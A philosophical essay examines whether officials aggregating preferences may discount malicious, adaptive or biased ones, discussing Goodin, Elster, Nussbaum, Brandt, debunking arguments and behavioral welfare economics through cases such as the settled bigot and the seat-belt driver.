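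The hardest case for this project is a man who wants a small, harmless minority out of his town, knows all the relevant facts, has thought the matter over calmly and is at peace with himself. Nothing this settled bigot could learn would change his mind, so any reason within his own preferences for ignoring this one has to come from the other things he wants.

### Why rights come too late

A right to stay in one's home would protect the minority whatever the bigot wants, so Goodin has to explain why rights aren't enough. His first difficulty is what they cover. Liberals often say that rights cover conduct that concerns nobody else, but the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that all conduct affects somebody. John Stuart Mill, whom Stephen was criticising, hadn't denied this. He treated conduct as private if it left alone those interests of other people that ought to be considered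 rights. Goodin points out that this is circular, because it uses rights to define the private sphere and then uses the private sphere to justify the rights.

Goodin finds a better basis in respect for persons. The philosopher Stanley Benn describes a person as an agent who has projects and can judge how well they are going, and he takes respecting people to mean leaving them room to pursue those projects. Goodin accepts this but thinks it supports more than rights, because people also show respect or disrespect through their attitudes and motives, even when they never act on them. Suppose a state counts the bigots' satisfaction in favour of expelling a minority, finds that expulsion wins, and then stops because the minority has a right to stay. Nobody has to move, but officials have already treated contempt for these people as a reason to remove them. Goodin would keep rights as a backup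 for preferences the filter misses, but he denies that rights can replace the filter.

American criminal courts already do something similar with evidence. If the police find a gun in an unlawful search, the judge may keep it from the jury, even though the gun is real and relevant to guilt. Goodin mentions this as a rare case where the law restricts what goes into a decision, and adds that a right against random searches doesn't logically require excluding the evidence.

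A bigot whose wish is ignored can make the same complaint. He can argue, as Hart does, that ignoring it undercounts him, and on Goodin's own account officials can insult him by the way they reach a decision. He loses that complaint only if his other preferences are their reason for ignoring the wish.

### Choices that mislead

People's choices often misrepresent their preferences. People may lack information, fail to foresee their own later desires, react to how the options are framed, or want to avoid responsibility. Elsewhere in the same book, Goodin cites psychological evidence that most people will choose a worse outcome for which they can disclaim responsibility over a less bad one that others could blame on them. For example, if a daughter leaves her father's treatment to chance because she couldn't bear to have chosen wrongly, that doesn't show that she prefers the worse result.

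Goodin's main example is smoking. He reports that the World Health Organization defines addiction in terms of trying to stop and being unable to. He therefore thinks a smoker's failed attempts to quit are better evidence of what the smoker wants than his cigarette purchases, and that governments should rely on those attempts when deciding whether to discourage the next generation from starting.

In a footnote to *Laundering preferences*, Goodin admits there may be something "fishy" about forcing people to go through with deals for their own benefit, and that people are entitled to make some market choices badly. But he thinks it would be worse for officials to base a collective decision on a preference they know to be misleading, if they can learn what people want more accurately by asking them or by careful inference.

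That condition is hard to meet when people have no settled preference behind their choices. Libertarian paternalists, who want governments to arrange people's options so that better choices are easier, rely on the same gap between choices and preferences. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, points out that the social environment also affects which preferences people adopt. When someone has no settled preference, an official who corrects their choice is picking one of several preferences they might have ended up with, rather than recovering what they wanted all along.

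None of this touches the settled bigot. His demands report his preferences accurately, so officials have nothing to correct.

### Mutual forbearance

People often agree to give up chances to gain at one another's expense, and Goodin thinks they can do the same with meddlesome preferences. Suppose two religious communities of equal size share a city. Each would gain 3 units from a ban on the other's street processions and lose 10 from a ban on its own. With both bans, each community ends up at −7, whereas with neither it stays at 0. Each therefore has a reason to let officials ignore its wish for a ban if they also ignore the other's. Goodin allows the agreement to be unspoken or even hypothetical, and says that ignoring the two wishes then follows from what each community wants overall.

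The bargain works because each side can hurt the other. A bigot who offers mutual tolerance to twenty people in a town of ten thousand gives up something and gets nothing back, because twenty people can't ban anything. Goodin acknowledges near the end of the chapter that majorities can be sure they will never need the forbearance of some persistent minorities, and that only internalised moral principles can explain why majorities accept rules protecting such groups. So this justification works best between rivals of similar strength and fails where the victims are few and weak.

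A defender who is allowed to consider hypothetical agreements might ask what the bigot would accept if he didn't know which group he belonged to. He might well agree to tolerance, if only to protect himself. But an official who reasons this way replaces the bigot's actual preferences with those of a man who doesn't know he is a bigot.

### Wanting to want something else

Some people reject some of their own preferences. A judge may dislike a defendant but, because she is a judge, want not to be moved by the dislike. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, central to his account of what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Goodin says that when someone is too weak-willed to live up to such a desire, officials can respect it by counting the preferences he wishes he had and ignoring those he wishes he didn't.

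Suppose a smoker's office votes on whether to open a smoking room. Because of his craving, he wants the room with strength 8. He also wishes, with strength 3, that the craving had no influence on him. If officials go by strength alone, the craving wins, so Goodin needs a reason for letting the weaker wish cancel it. He concedes in a footnote that if preferences differ only in strength, nothing justifies systematically favouring a weak second-order preference over a strong first-order one. He says the justification must appeal to people's self-image and self-respect, or to a distinction between what people value and what moves them.

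He takes that distinction from Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), which criticises Frankfurt's theory. Watson argues that second-order wishes are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. What matters to Watson is whether a desire expresses what the person judges to be worthwhile. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player really does want to injure his opponent, but he sees no value in it at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

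This gives Goodin what he needs, but it also changes his argument. A wish has authority when it expresses the person's values, and a wish about another wish may not do that. Watson's example is a man with a puritan upbringing who now thinks sexual pleasure is worth pursuing but still feels the old inhibitions. He may well wish he had no sexual desires, and that wish may be only a leftover of his upbringing. An official who honoured it because it was second-order would be overriding the man's own values.

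*It's Easy Being Free* points out that someone whose desires clash with her wishes about them may also revise the wishes to fit the desires, and that this could even be the more rational course. A woman who has long wished she were less ambitious may decide that her ambition was fine and the wish was a mistake. If officials had discounted her ambition during those years out of respect for her higher-order preference, they would have backed the wish she later rejected.

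Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person, when calm and undeceived, would say make for a good and defensible life. He admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have worked this out. When they haven't, an official who claims to apply their values has to supply part of the answer.

Someone who is ashamed of his prejudice gives officials a reason to ignore it, but someone who has thought his prejudice through and is proud of it doesn't. Used alone, a filter based on people's own preferences would therefore let through the prejudices that their holders defend most confidently.

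### The seat belt and the master

Goodin thinks officials can use a preference against someone who doesn't admit to having it. If the preferences someone acknowledges logically imply another one, he says, that preference is theirs too, "admit it or not", and it can override a stated preference that is less central to what they want. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who objected to external preferences). A driver is vividly aware of the risks of driving without a seat belt, but won't wear one because he finds it a nuisance. Given the driver's life plans and commitments, Dworkin thinks it safe to predict that his calculations contain an inconsistency. Goodin concludes that officials may use the driver's deeper, unstated preference to set aside his stated one.

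Gerald Dworkin's argument in *Paternalism* is more guarded than Goodin's quotation of it, which leaves out the assumption that the driver's life plans are those of the average person. Gerald Dworkin also assumes that the driver isn't trying to hurt himself, doesn't simply like living dangerously and resembles the rest of us in every other relevant respect. The inference is fairly safe given these assumptions, but that is because they specify what the driver wants. An official who meets a real driver doesn't know that they hold. Gerald Dworkin warns that disputes about what a rational person would agree to may be disguised disagreements about values, and mentions Christian Scientists, who may care more about rejecting "impure substances" than about staying alive.

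Gerald Dworkin also separates two kinds of driver. One gives huge weight to inconvenience. The other makes roughly the same calculation as everybody else and then ignores it, as Dworkin admits he does. He thinks the case for interfering is much stronger with the second driver, because it doesn't impose a good that the driver rejects. Goodin's implicit preferences are supposed to cover the first driver as well, where the case is weaker.

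Goodin's other example is the sadist, who enjoys humiliating others. The argument builds on the political theorist Jon Elster's account of a paradox in Hegel. A master wants his slave to recognise his power, but if he treats the slave like cattle, the slave's recognition is worth nothing to him. Similarly, Goodin argues, a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. If public policy degraded men to the level of dogs, as the sadist demands, his pleasure would disappear. His own preferences therefore imply that public policy should respect other people's dignity, and Goodin says officials must honour that implication even though the sadist insists on the opposite.

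The argument is ingenious, but it protects victims only from the demand for laws that degrade people in general. It gives officials a reason to reject those laws, but still counts the sadist's pleasure in private cruelty. It also makes the victim's dignity valuable to the sadist because he needs it in order to enjoy violating it. He might do best under a law that respected everyone's dignity but made an exception for him. And many people who hate others don't want recognition from them. The settled bigot wants the minority gone, and will be just as satisfied if they leave with their dignity intact.

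### Why add preferences up at all?

Goodin's remaining argument excludes even the settled bigot's preferences, because it depends on the officials' motive rather than his. Officials who decide by aggregating preferences have some reason for doing so, and that reason can limit which preferences they should count. Goodin compares this to Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery. If we respect people's choices because we respect their freedom, we have no reason to respect a choice to give up freedom. Goodin thinks Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy works the same way, since officials who aggregate preferences out of sympathy have no reason to count cruel ones.

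Chang presents Goodin's argument alongside Harsanyi's as a way of excluding preferences because of the logic of social decision, and builds his own theory on the same idea. But he accepts a conclusion that Goodin resists, that filtering preferences by their source makes his own theory neither utilitarian nor even welfarist. Welfarism is Sen's name for the view that only people's utilities matter when we rank states of affairs, so a welfarist cannot distinguish the sadist's gain from the starving person's.

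Goodin would reply that people's preferences include their reasons for wanting things. The smoker's case supports this, since officials who ignore his craving can appeal to his own values. The bigot's case does not. Officials may learn from his preferences that he acts from contempt, but the justification for giving that contempt no weight comes from their reason for aggregating preferences, not from the preferences themselves.

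People can also disagree about why officials should aggregate preferences. If officials do it out of sympathy, they have no reason to count malicious preferences. If they do it because every citizen is entitled to an equal say in how the town is run, a bigot can argue that his say extends to whatever he cares about, which is Hart's complaint again. Goodin concedes that theorists may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than internal reasons allow, and will then have to rely on ideals about what people ought to want.

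### What voters leave out by themselves

Officials may have less filtering to do than this suggests if, as Goodin thinks, people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. They do this partly as a strategy, hiding preferences that would hurt their case, but he thinks a deeper process is also at work. In private, people can act on selfish reasons that they could never put to a public meeting. He cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers' votes on public works after discussion differed greatly from how they had said they would vote. As they deliberated, the villagers gave more and more importance to the good of the community.

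Goodin's most interesting explanation starts from the tiny chance that one vote will decide an election, which is said to be smaller than the chance of dying on the way to the polls. Selfish benefits that depend on the result therefore can't explain why anyone votes. But people can get satisfaction from doing the right thing whatever the result, so those who turn out will tend to vote on principle. He cites evidence that when Americans re-elect presidents in good times, they are responding to the national economy, not their own finances. He says this explanation is his own, not that of the researchers who found the pattern.

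Attitudes to the future are another example. A person has some reason to care less about benefits that he may not live to enjoy. Goodin reports that, by mid-twentieth-century mortality figures, the risk of death alone would justify a forty-year-old American in discounting the future by about 0.4 per cent a year, and an Indian of the same age by 2.15 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, a benefit worth $1,000 in twenty years' time would be worth about $923 now to the American and $653 to the Indian. Yet voters support public projects that will bring little benefit until they are dead. Goodin takes this as a sign that people apply different preferences as citizens than as private individuals.

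Goodin discusses two economists, A. C. Pigou and Otto Eckstein, who thought planners would need to override citizens' short time horizons. If Goodin is right, planners would seldom need to. This is an advantage, because people who leave out their own selfish preferences don't need an official to judge them.

But voters leave out different preferences from those Ronald Dworkin would exclude. He wanted to count only what people want for themselves, which is what Goodin's voters suppress when they express their views about how everyone should live. If voters laundered their preferences as Goodin describes and officials then removed everything Dworkin called external, little or nothing would be left to count. Goodin also says that principled malevolence can survive self-laundering, and he concedes in a footnote that people may behave more fanatically in politics than in private life because a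 single vote has almost no effect. A settled bigot who might hesitate to expel a neighbour if he had to bear the consequences could still vote for the expulsion.

### Keeping contempt off the record

Goodin leaves it to policymakers to filter out the preferences that voters don't remove themselves. Policymakers need enough independence to set aside mistaken demands, but not so much that they can ignore the public. He would rely on elections to hold them accountable. Voters tend to judge officials on what they have done, so an official can override a preference now and answer for it later, when people see the results. This works best where people will eventually be grateful, as the smoker might be.

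Bigots may never be grateful for having their preferences ignored, so for them Goodin proposes changing the rules of parliamentary debate. The British House of Commons already forbids members to speak disrespectfully of the monarch, and members of the American Congress may not disparage any state of the Union or personally abuse the president or one another. Goodin would extend the same protection to citizens and groups of citizens. Members couldn't then offer contempt for a minority as a reason for a bill, and the bill's official history wouldn't contain such reasons. Under these rules, the Speaker can intervene whether or not the insulted member objects, and no member can waive the protection.

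Goodin doesn't claim much for his rule. Legislators could still pass measures meant to hurt a minority, and could boast of their motives outside the chamber. Ronald Dworkin had thought it futile to instruct legislators to disregard their constituents' prejudices, because voters would replace anyone who did. Goodin replies that under his rule legislators can still vote as their constituents wish. He calls the result a polite fiction, but a valuable one, because people confer dignity and indignity largely through symbols.

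The proposal isn't an input filter by Goodin's own definition, though, because the legislature would still count the bigots' preferences in full through their representatives' votes. It would only keep the reasons out of the record. That spares the minority an official insult, but people who despise them can still outvote them. Rights can prevent the expulsion but don't change what anyone says about it, so a state that wanted to prevent both the insult and the expulsion would need rights as well as the proposal.

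Even a polite fiction needs the majority's consent, because majorities can amend constitutions and replace politicians who defend unpopular rules. Goodin is encouraged that Americans, who show little regard for constitutional rights, have made so few serious demands to repeal them. He thinks this suggests that people with perverse preferences may sometimes tolerate, and even appreciate, institutions that frustrate those preferences.

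### When the person disagrees

Goodin gives two reasons why his laundering is milder than ordinary paternalism. Officials justify it by the person's actual preferences, not by "true interests" he doesn't share, and they only disregard some of his votes or demands, without forcing him to do anything. The first reason works for the smoker, who has told people he wants to stop. It is much weaker for the seat-belt driver, who denies having the deeper preference. To him, that preference looks much like a true interest somebody has assigned to him.

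The driver could reject the inference by saying that his life plans aren't average, in which case the official has the facts wrong. Or he could admit that his preferences conflict, but decide that he cares less about a long life than he had thought. The conflict means he must give something up, but doesn't determine what. Goodin says that the more central preference should prevail, and compares this to the way Ronald Dworkin finds unstated rights in a constitution, which can then override less central stated ones. One weakness of this comparison is that an official can ask the driver whether he has understood him correctly, which judges can't do with a constitution.

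A person's denial doesn't settle the matter, since addicts and people in a panic deny things they later admit. Gerald Dworkin looks for safeguards in actual or reasonably predictable consent. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said while hearing the Sirens, so they were obeying him when they refused to release him. A parent who restricts a child has no such instruction and is in effect betting that the child will one day approve. Dworkin notes that some philosophers have extended this to adults, arguing that whoever interferes with them is only doing what they would do if they were fully rational. He sees no gain in disguising interference that way. He would put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, and would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty.

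His subject is coercion, and Goodin can fairly say that disregarding a demand is less serious than tying someone up. But if the demand was to be left alone, the practical difference may be small. If officials don't count the driver's objection and a seat-belt law passes as a result, he will have to wear the belt.

That leaves Goodin's hope that people will later be grateful as the main test. It is better than no test, because an official can fail it, but the official's own policy may have produced the gratitude. A driver who no longer minds wearing a seat belt after ten years may have realized that he had exaggerated the inconvenience, or he may have got used to it, and he would thank the official in either case.

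## Does a biased origin count against a preference?

How much the driver's thanks are worth depends on what produced them, which suggests a new way to deal with the settled bigot's wish to be rid of the minority. Suppose he picked up his contempt at five from a father who had lost his job and needed somebody to blame, and nothing about the minority had any part in it. We would still need an argument for giving his preference less weight because of this origin, since every preference has some cause and few people chose theirs.

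### From beliefs to wants

A debunking argument is an argument that an attitude deserves less trust because of what caused it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the standard form for beliefs. In the form below, S is a person, p is what S believes and X is the cause of that belief.

- Causal premise: X explains why S believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
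- Conclusion: S has no justification for believing that p.

If a woman tosses a coin to decide whether a bridge is safe, her belief is unjustified, even if the bridge is safe.

The causal premise requires more than an irrelevant cause in a belief's history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but that is no objection to relativity. The cause has to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth also contributes to it. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx may later have found good reasons for these views and kept believing them for those reasons. The conclusion is also modest, since the belief may still be true, and people who deny it may have equally bad causes for denying it.

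Wants are harder to debunk than beliefs because they aren't true or false. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, proposes that they can still be fitting or unfitting. Fear of bears is fitting only if bears are dangerous, and wanting something as a means is fitting only if it would be a good means. For things people want for their own sake, he tentatively suggests that the want must be authentically the person's own and must not do the person serious harm. If a man learns that a hypnotist at a party gave him his desire to dance like a chicken, he has less reason to keep it, because the discovery rules out the likely ways he could have acquired a fitting desire. An irrelevant cause alone doesn't have this effect. Hunger once led Schechter to open his fridge and discover that the bulb had burned out. Hunger has nothing to do with bulbs, but his belief was still justified because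 he saw that the bulb was out.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume reply that nothing can make an ultimate desire unfitting, and Schechter accepts that, if they are right, nobody can debunk one. The debunking argument would apply to desires without adjustment if desires were beliefs about what is good or about what one has reason to do. Archer argues against both versions of this view in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*

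Preference utilitarians have a further difficulty. Kahane points out that debunking people's basic values makes sense only if some values are independent of anyone's attitudes, so that those attitudes could be mistaken about them. A theorist who thinks things are good for people because they want them can't appeal to such values, and one who accepts such values should wonder why we add up preferences at all. Also, a preference counts because somebody has it, so showing that the person has no justification for it doesn't yet show that it should count for less. The debunker has to show that the bad cause matters on a preference view, for example because the person wouldn't have the preference if they knew more, or because it isn't really theirs.

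### Sour grapes

A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If somebody else then gets the grapes, the fox has no complaint based on his preferences, although he has those preferences only because he was going to be left out. Elster, in *Sour grapes*, calls preferences like this adaptive because, without the person noticing, they shrink to fit what is available. He contrasts them with preferences that change through learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to like it has only got used to it, rather than learned, if he would prefer the country again as soon as he returned there. Elster also contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning, in which a Stoic or a Buddhist sets out to want only what he can have.

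Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution. He imagines that it gave people more but raised their hopes faster, leaving them less satisfied. The figures below, invented to fit his description, show the total satisfaction in three kinds of society.

| | Pre-industrial | Industrial | Industrial, with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Judged by industrial wants | 50 | 80 | 120 |

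Before the change, the villagers' satisfaction is 100 and they want nothing else. Afterwards it is 80, but they wouldn't go back, and they long for a society that doesn't exist yet. A utilitarian who compares 100 with 80 must regret the change. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the villagers had been content out of resignation, and the wants that later frustrated them were their own. He thinks a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction, which is also why we wouldn't solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

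This requires some idea of an autonomous want, and Elster admits that he has no definition. His partial test is that a change in the available options shouldn't reverse a person's ranking of two options. A free civilian might prefer being free to being a camp prisoner, and being a prisoner to being a guard. If, once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than a free man, his preferences fail the test.

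Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that without a definition Elster can't explain why adaptation is bad and character planning isn't. Colburn locates the fault in covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox can keep despising the grapes only while he doesn't realise that he does so because he can't reach them, whereas the Stoic knows what he is doing. The fault can't merely be that adaptation is unconscious, because people don't consciously make themselves hungry or sleepy either.

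Even with this repair, discounting is an odd response to adaptation. Officials who discount malice weaken a demand that would hurt somebody. But if they discount the fox's indifference to grapes, they still don't know whether he would like some, and he gets none unless they replace his indifference with some other judgement.

### Taught to want less

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum supplied such a judgement in her work on women who grow up poor and under male authority. A girl who watches her brothers eat first and go to school may come to think she is owed less and say that she is content. If a government aims only to satisfy preferences, her contentment becomes a reason to leave things as they are. Nussbaum would instead judge the girl's situation by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, getting an education and taking part in politics, whether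 or not she asks for them.

Nussbaum's list mostly determines which preferences are discounted, which is a problem for anyone who wants a filter based on origin. Oppression causes the submissive wife's contentment, but it also causes the slave's hatred of slavery, and nobody would discount the slave's wish to be free for that reason. To treat the two differently, we have to judge their content and say which is good to want. People who disagree with the list can complain that Nussbaum has ranked their values below hers. She partly meets this complaint by requiring only that people have the options, so a woman with enough to eat may still choose to fast. But this doesn't satisfy a woman who thinks it wrong for her daughters to have the option.

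### Would the preference survive the facts?

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that needs no list of worthwhile things. The person who has a desire brings to mind all the relevant facts, vividly, repeatedly and at suitable times, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The desire is rational if it would survive this and irrational otherwise. The cheese-hater in Smart's example might lose his disgust after dwelling often enough on the fact that no shock will follow. Desires that come from bad luck or bad teaching are the most likely to fade, so a desire's origin is a clue, but the verdict depends on whether the desire would last.

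The test can reject good preferences and pass bad ones. A woman who plans, for excellent reasons, to give her brother a kidney might lose the desire if she watched many accurate films of the operation. A prejudice learned early enough may survive any amount of information, as the settled bigot's already has.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raises a deeper objection. As Murphy (1999) reports it, she holds that a person who took in enough information to judge whole ways of life would be so changed that her desires would have no authority over the person she used to be. Brandt has the beginnings of a reply. According to a note in Rosati's *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), he thought that people have a standing desire for their other desires to accord with reality. Someone with that desire has a reason to care what the test would show. But the woman with the kidney may have it too,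 and she would still be right not to watch the films.

According to Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the political philosopher Richard Arneson holds that a person's welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideally extended deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. These resemble Harsanyi's true preferences, but include only what people want for themselves. Arneson's point is that the state needn't take sides about what a good life is. The good, he writes, is "an empty basket that is filled for each individual" by that individual's considered evaluations.

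Voorhoeve objects that people can change what they put in the basket without making any mistake. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a rich banker with a banker's tastes. On a scale from 0 for the worst combination of life and tastes to 1 for the best, he rates his present life 0.8 and life as a contented banker 0.3. After the change, he would rate the banker's life 1. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, and his wish not to become that sort of person counts for nothing. If we judge by his present preferences, his welfare falls to 0.3, and we would have to call him badly off even years later, when he is happy and has no regrets. Averaging his preferences over his life doesn't help much. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, he might score higher by taking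 evening classes in art appreciation that he now considers worthless.

Voorhoeve sets aside preference changes that come from coercion, oppression, damage to a person's thinking or unduly limiting surroundings, since these might discredit what the person says afterwards. Here we need to know the history of people's preferences to decide whose deliberation to trust, even though ideal deliberation was supposed to tell us which preferences to trust without looking into their history.

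### Three things called bias

People call a preference biased when it rests on a false belief, when it favours the holder's own group, or when it has an evolved or emotional cause. One person can be biased in all these ways at once. For example, a mother may wrongly think her son is the most gifted pupil in town, want him to get the town's only scholarship, and love him in part because natural selection favoured parents who cared for their young.

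The case for filtering is strongest when a preference rests on a false belief. Suppose a mother wants her son to have a scholarship because she believes that he is the most gifted child and that the most gifted child should get it, but his marks are middling. Officials who acted on her preference would defeat her own purpose. The same is true of a man who drinks a litre of sweetened juice a day because he thinks it protects his heart. Debunking works in these cases because it targets a belief. It is especially telling if the mother, like a doting mother in Kahane's paper, would admire whatever her son did and would have admired the opposite just as much. But officials can correct only the part of the preference that depends on the mistake. If the mother would want her son to have the scholarship whatever his marks, learning about them will not change her preference.

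A mother can favour her own child without being wrong about any fact. There is still a reason not to let her preference decide. If a committee added up everyone's wishes, a boy with two parents and four grandparents would be chosen over a cleverer orphan. That is unfair to the orphan, and it would be just as unfair if the family had learned to favour the boy from a book on child-rearing. So the objection is to what the favouritism does to other people, whatever its origin. It doesn't apply to the mother's wish to read to her son at bedtime, which takes nothing from the orphan that he had a claim to.

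Some philosophers argue that evolutionary origins discredit the belief that we have special duties to those close to us. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* replies that if people can recognise good reasons in ethics, a purely causal account of their ethical beliefs may leave out as much as a purely causal account of competent mathematics would.

The case for discounting a preference because of its origin is weakest when the preference merely has an evolved or emotional cause. Humans probably like sweet food because it led their ancestors to ripe fruit, and they still like it now that sugar is cheap. But someone who likes cake isn't claiming that sweetness is good independently of anyone's liking it, so there is no such fact for them to be wrong about. Schechter thinks no discovery about the causes of hunger or thirst could make them less rational, and a sweet tooth seems similar.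 He does think a person's taste for jazz may lose some standing if it began as a teenager's wish to be different, though he notes that people resist this example more than his others. If sugar is ruining a man's teeth, his wish to keep them already counts against his wish for sugar, like the wishes that outweighed the cherry pie.

Parental love is no more vulnerable to this kind of argument. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral and only removes the argument that the attitude must be justified because everyone shares it. Kahane thinks the explanation can also undermine the belief that the attitude is justified, if that belief rests only on intuition. The mother might therefore have to give up a theory about why she ought to love her son, but her love never depended on a theory. And if an evolved cause were enough to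 discount a preference, we would also have to discount the wish to avoid pain.

### When the holder knows the cause

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that a preference's origin stops mattering once a person has learned of it and kept the preference. Pigliucci (2013), in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*, reports a talk in which Elga gave three grounds for reconsidering a preference. Learning its origin may give evidence against a claim the preference depends on, show that this isn't what the person really prefers, or reveal a conflict with other preferences that ought to prevail. For example, if you discover that an assassin has given you a craving for the glass of water on your desk, you shouldn't drink it, because it is probably poisoned. Without one of these grounds, Elga sees nothing irrational in keeping the preference, however strange its origin. Someone who finds old friends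 dull after starting antidepressants may be alarmed by the coincidence, but the drug may have let them see something true about those friends, and they may still see it after they stop taking the drug.

Elga's answer implies that anyone adding up preferences should give full weight to one that survives this kind of review. A suspicious origin is a good reason to re-examine a preference, because bad origins and bad preferences often go together, but it is no reason to discount a preference that passes.

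However, the cause may have shaped the review as well as the preference. Colburn describes a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If someone explains how her upbringing produced that wish, she may well be grateful for her upbringing. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, call Frankfurt's account of what makes a desire a person's own the most influential one. On that account, her approval settles the matter. Friedman thinks the woman's reluctance to wash the dishes may be the more autonomous part of her. Schechter's condition for ultimate desires leaves room for both answers, since it requires them to be authentically due to the subject "or ratified by" the subject. A hypnotised guest who learns why he wants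 to dance and happily goes on dancing has ratified his desire, even though it didn't come from him.

The contrary answer would discount too many preferences unless officials can show that the cause impaired the person's ability to reconsider, and didn't just produce the preference. It isn't enough to show that the woman would have approved of whatever she had been brought up to want. Most people would have loved other parents if they had been born to them, and nobody discounts their love for the ones they have. Colburn's complaint about covert influence also no longer applies once she knows how she came to have the preference, unless something hidden is producing her approval too. The best check may be to let people try the alternatives without committing themselves, as Elster suggests for informed preferences generally, although he worries that too much of this would leave them with less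 character. If she has had money of her own and a real chance to leave, and she still chooses obedience, it is hard to name anything wrong with her preference except that other people dislike it.

The settled bigot may also shrug when he hears about his father, and say that he has since thought it over for himself. On Elga's view, his preference keeps its full weight unless it depends on some false claim about the minority. On the opposing view, it loses weight, but so may the tolerance of his neighbour, whose father was a shopkeeper who taught his children to be polite to everyone because he needed customers. Neither father was thinking about what the minority deserved, so any reason to count the neighbour's preference but not the bigot's must be something other than where the preferences came from.

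## Can an observer tell a bias from a preference?

We know where the bigot's contempt came from only because its origin was part of the example. An official who wanted to discount biased preferences would have to work from what people do and say, and decide which parts of it are mistakes. Economists met this difficulty when experiments showed that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter to them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it, while others said whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. Every student was choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12.

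Being given a mug a few minutes earlier hardly seems a reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the difference doesn't show whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers too little. Some mistakes are easier to identify. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes one if it buys energy on a more expensive tariff than it needs to, because the energy is the same and people prefer to pay less for it. There is no such agreed ranking of mugs and money, or of deciding something oneself and leaving it to someone better qualified.

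### Setting aside suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without knowing what people really want. They use choices themselves as the guide to welfare, rather than as evidence of something deeper. Their method separates the options a person chooses between from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner doesn't regard as relevant, such as which option is the default. One option is then better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. Someone who behaves like the median student in both versions of the mug experiment prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, whether she is selling or choosing. At $5 she would keep a mug she owned but wouldn't give up the money to get one, so the method ranks neither the mug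 nor the $5 above the other. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that this approach avoids assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

Planners can reduce the ambiguity by leaving out some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made in situations where other evidence, such as findings from psychology or brain science, suggests that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain often step into the road after looking only to the left, and some of them die. They step out because they misunderstand their options, not because they want to be hit. A planner would set those choices aside and look at what the same people do when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation and conflicts with choices made in other situations.

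This cautious filter doesn't exclude the preferences of a settled bigot, who fully understands his options. It also leaves many conflicts unresolved. A man may choose fruit today for tomorrow's lunch, then want cake when lunch arrives. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet affected it, and others would trust the later one because only then could he appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this. If the planner asks the man which choice should count, his answer is another choice, made away from the cake, and the planner would need a further reason to give it special authority.

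The method also has trouble with people who care about who chooses. A planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can ask which she would pick, because the colour is the same whoever picks it. But if she wants a car that she has chosen herself, the planner can't choose it for her. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest treating conditions that concern the act of choosing as ancillary, though they allow other analysts to draw the line elsewhere. A planner who follows their suggestion sets aside the wish to decide without any evidence that it is a bias. The planner never counts the wish as something a person wants, and at most it makes the person's other choices harder to interpret.

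### The agent inside the shell

Other economists want to correct people's choices instead of leaving some of them out. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The libertarian paternalists Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler describe those preferences as the ones people would show with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to Harsanyi's account of true preferences, although Sunstein and Thaler want to use it to design cafeterias and pension schemes. Hausman lists overconfidence, short-sightedness and conformity among the flaws that can distort a preference.

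Infante and colleagues describe how one group of economists would help a doctor choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but his answers were inconsistent. The economists fit a model to his answers that allows for two supposed biases, a tendency to misjudge probabilities and a tendency to feel losses more than equal gains. They then reset both to the values an ideally rational person would have, and the doctor chooses according to the preferences that remain. But the survey answers can't show whether these tendencies are biases. If the patient would mind losing his eyesight more than he would enjoy regaining it, the correction removes part of what he cares about.

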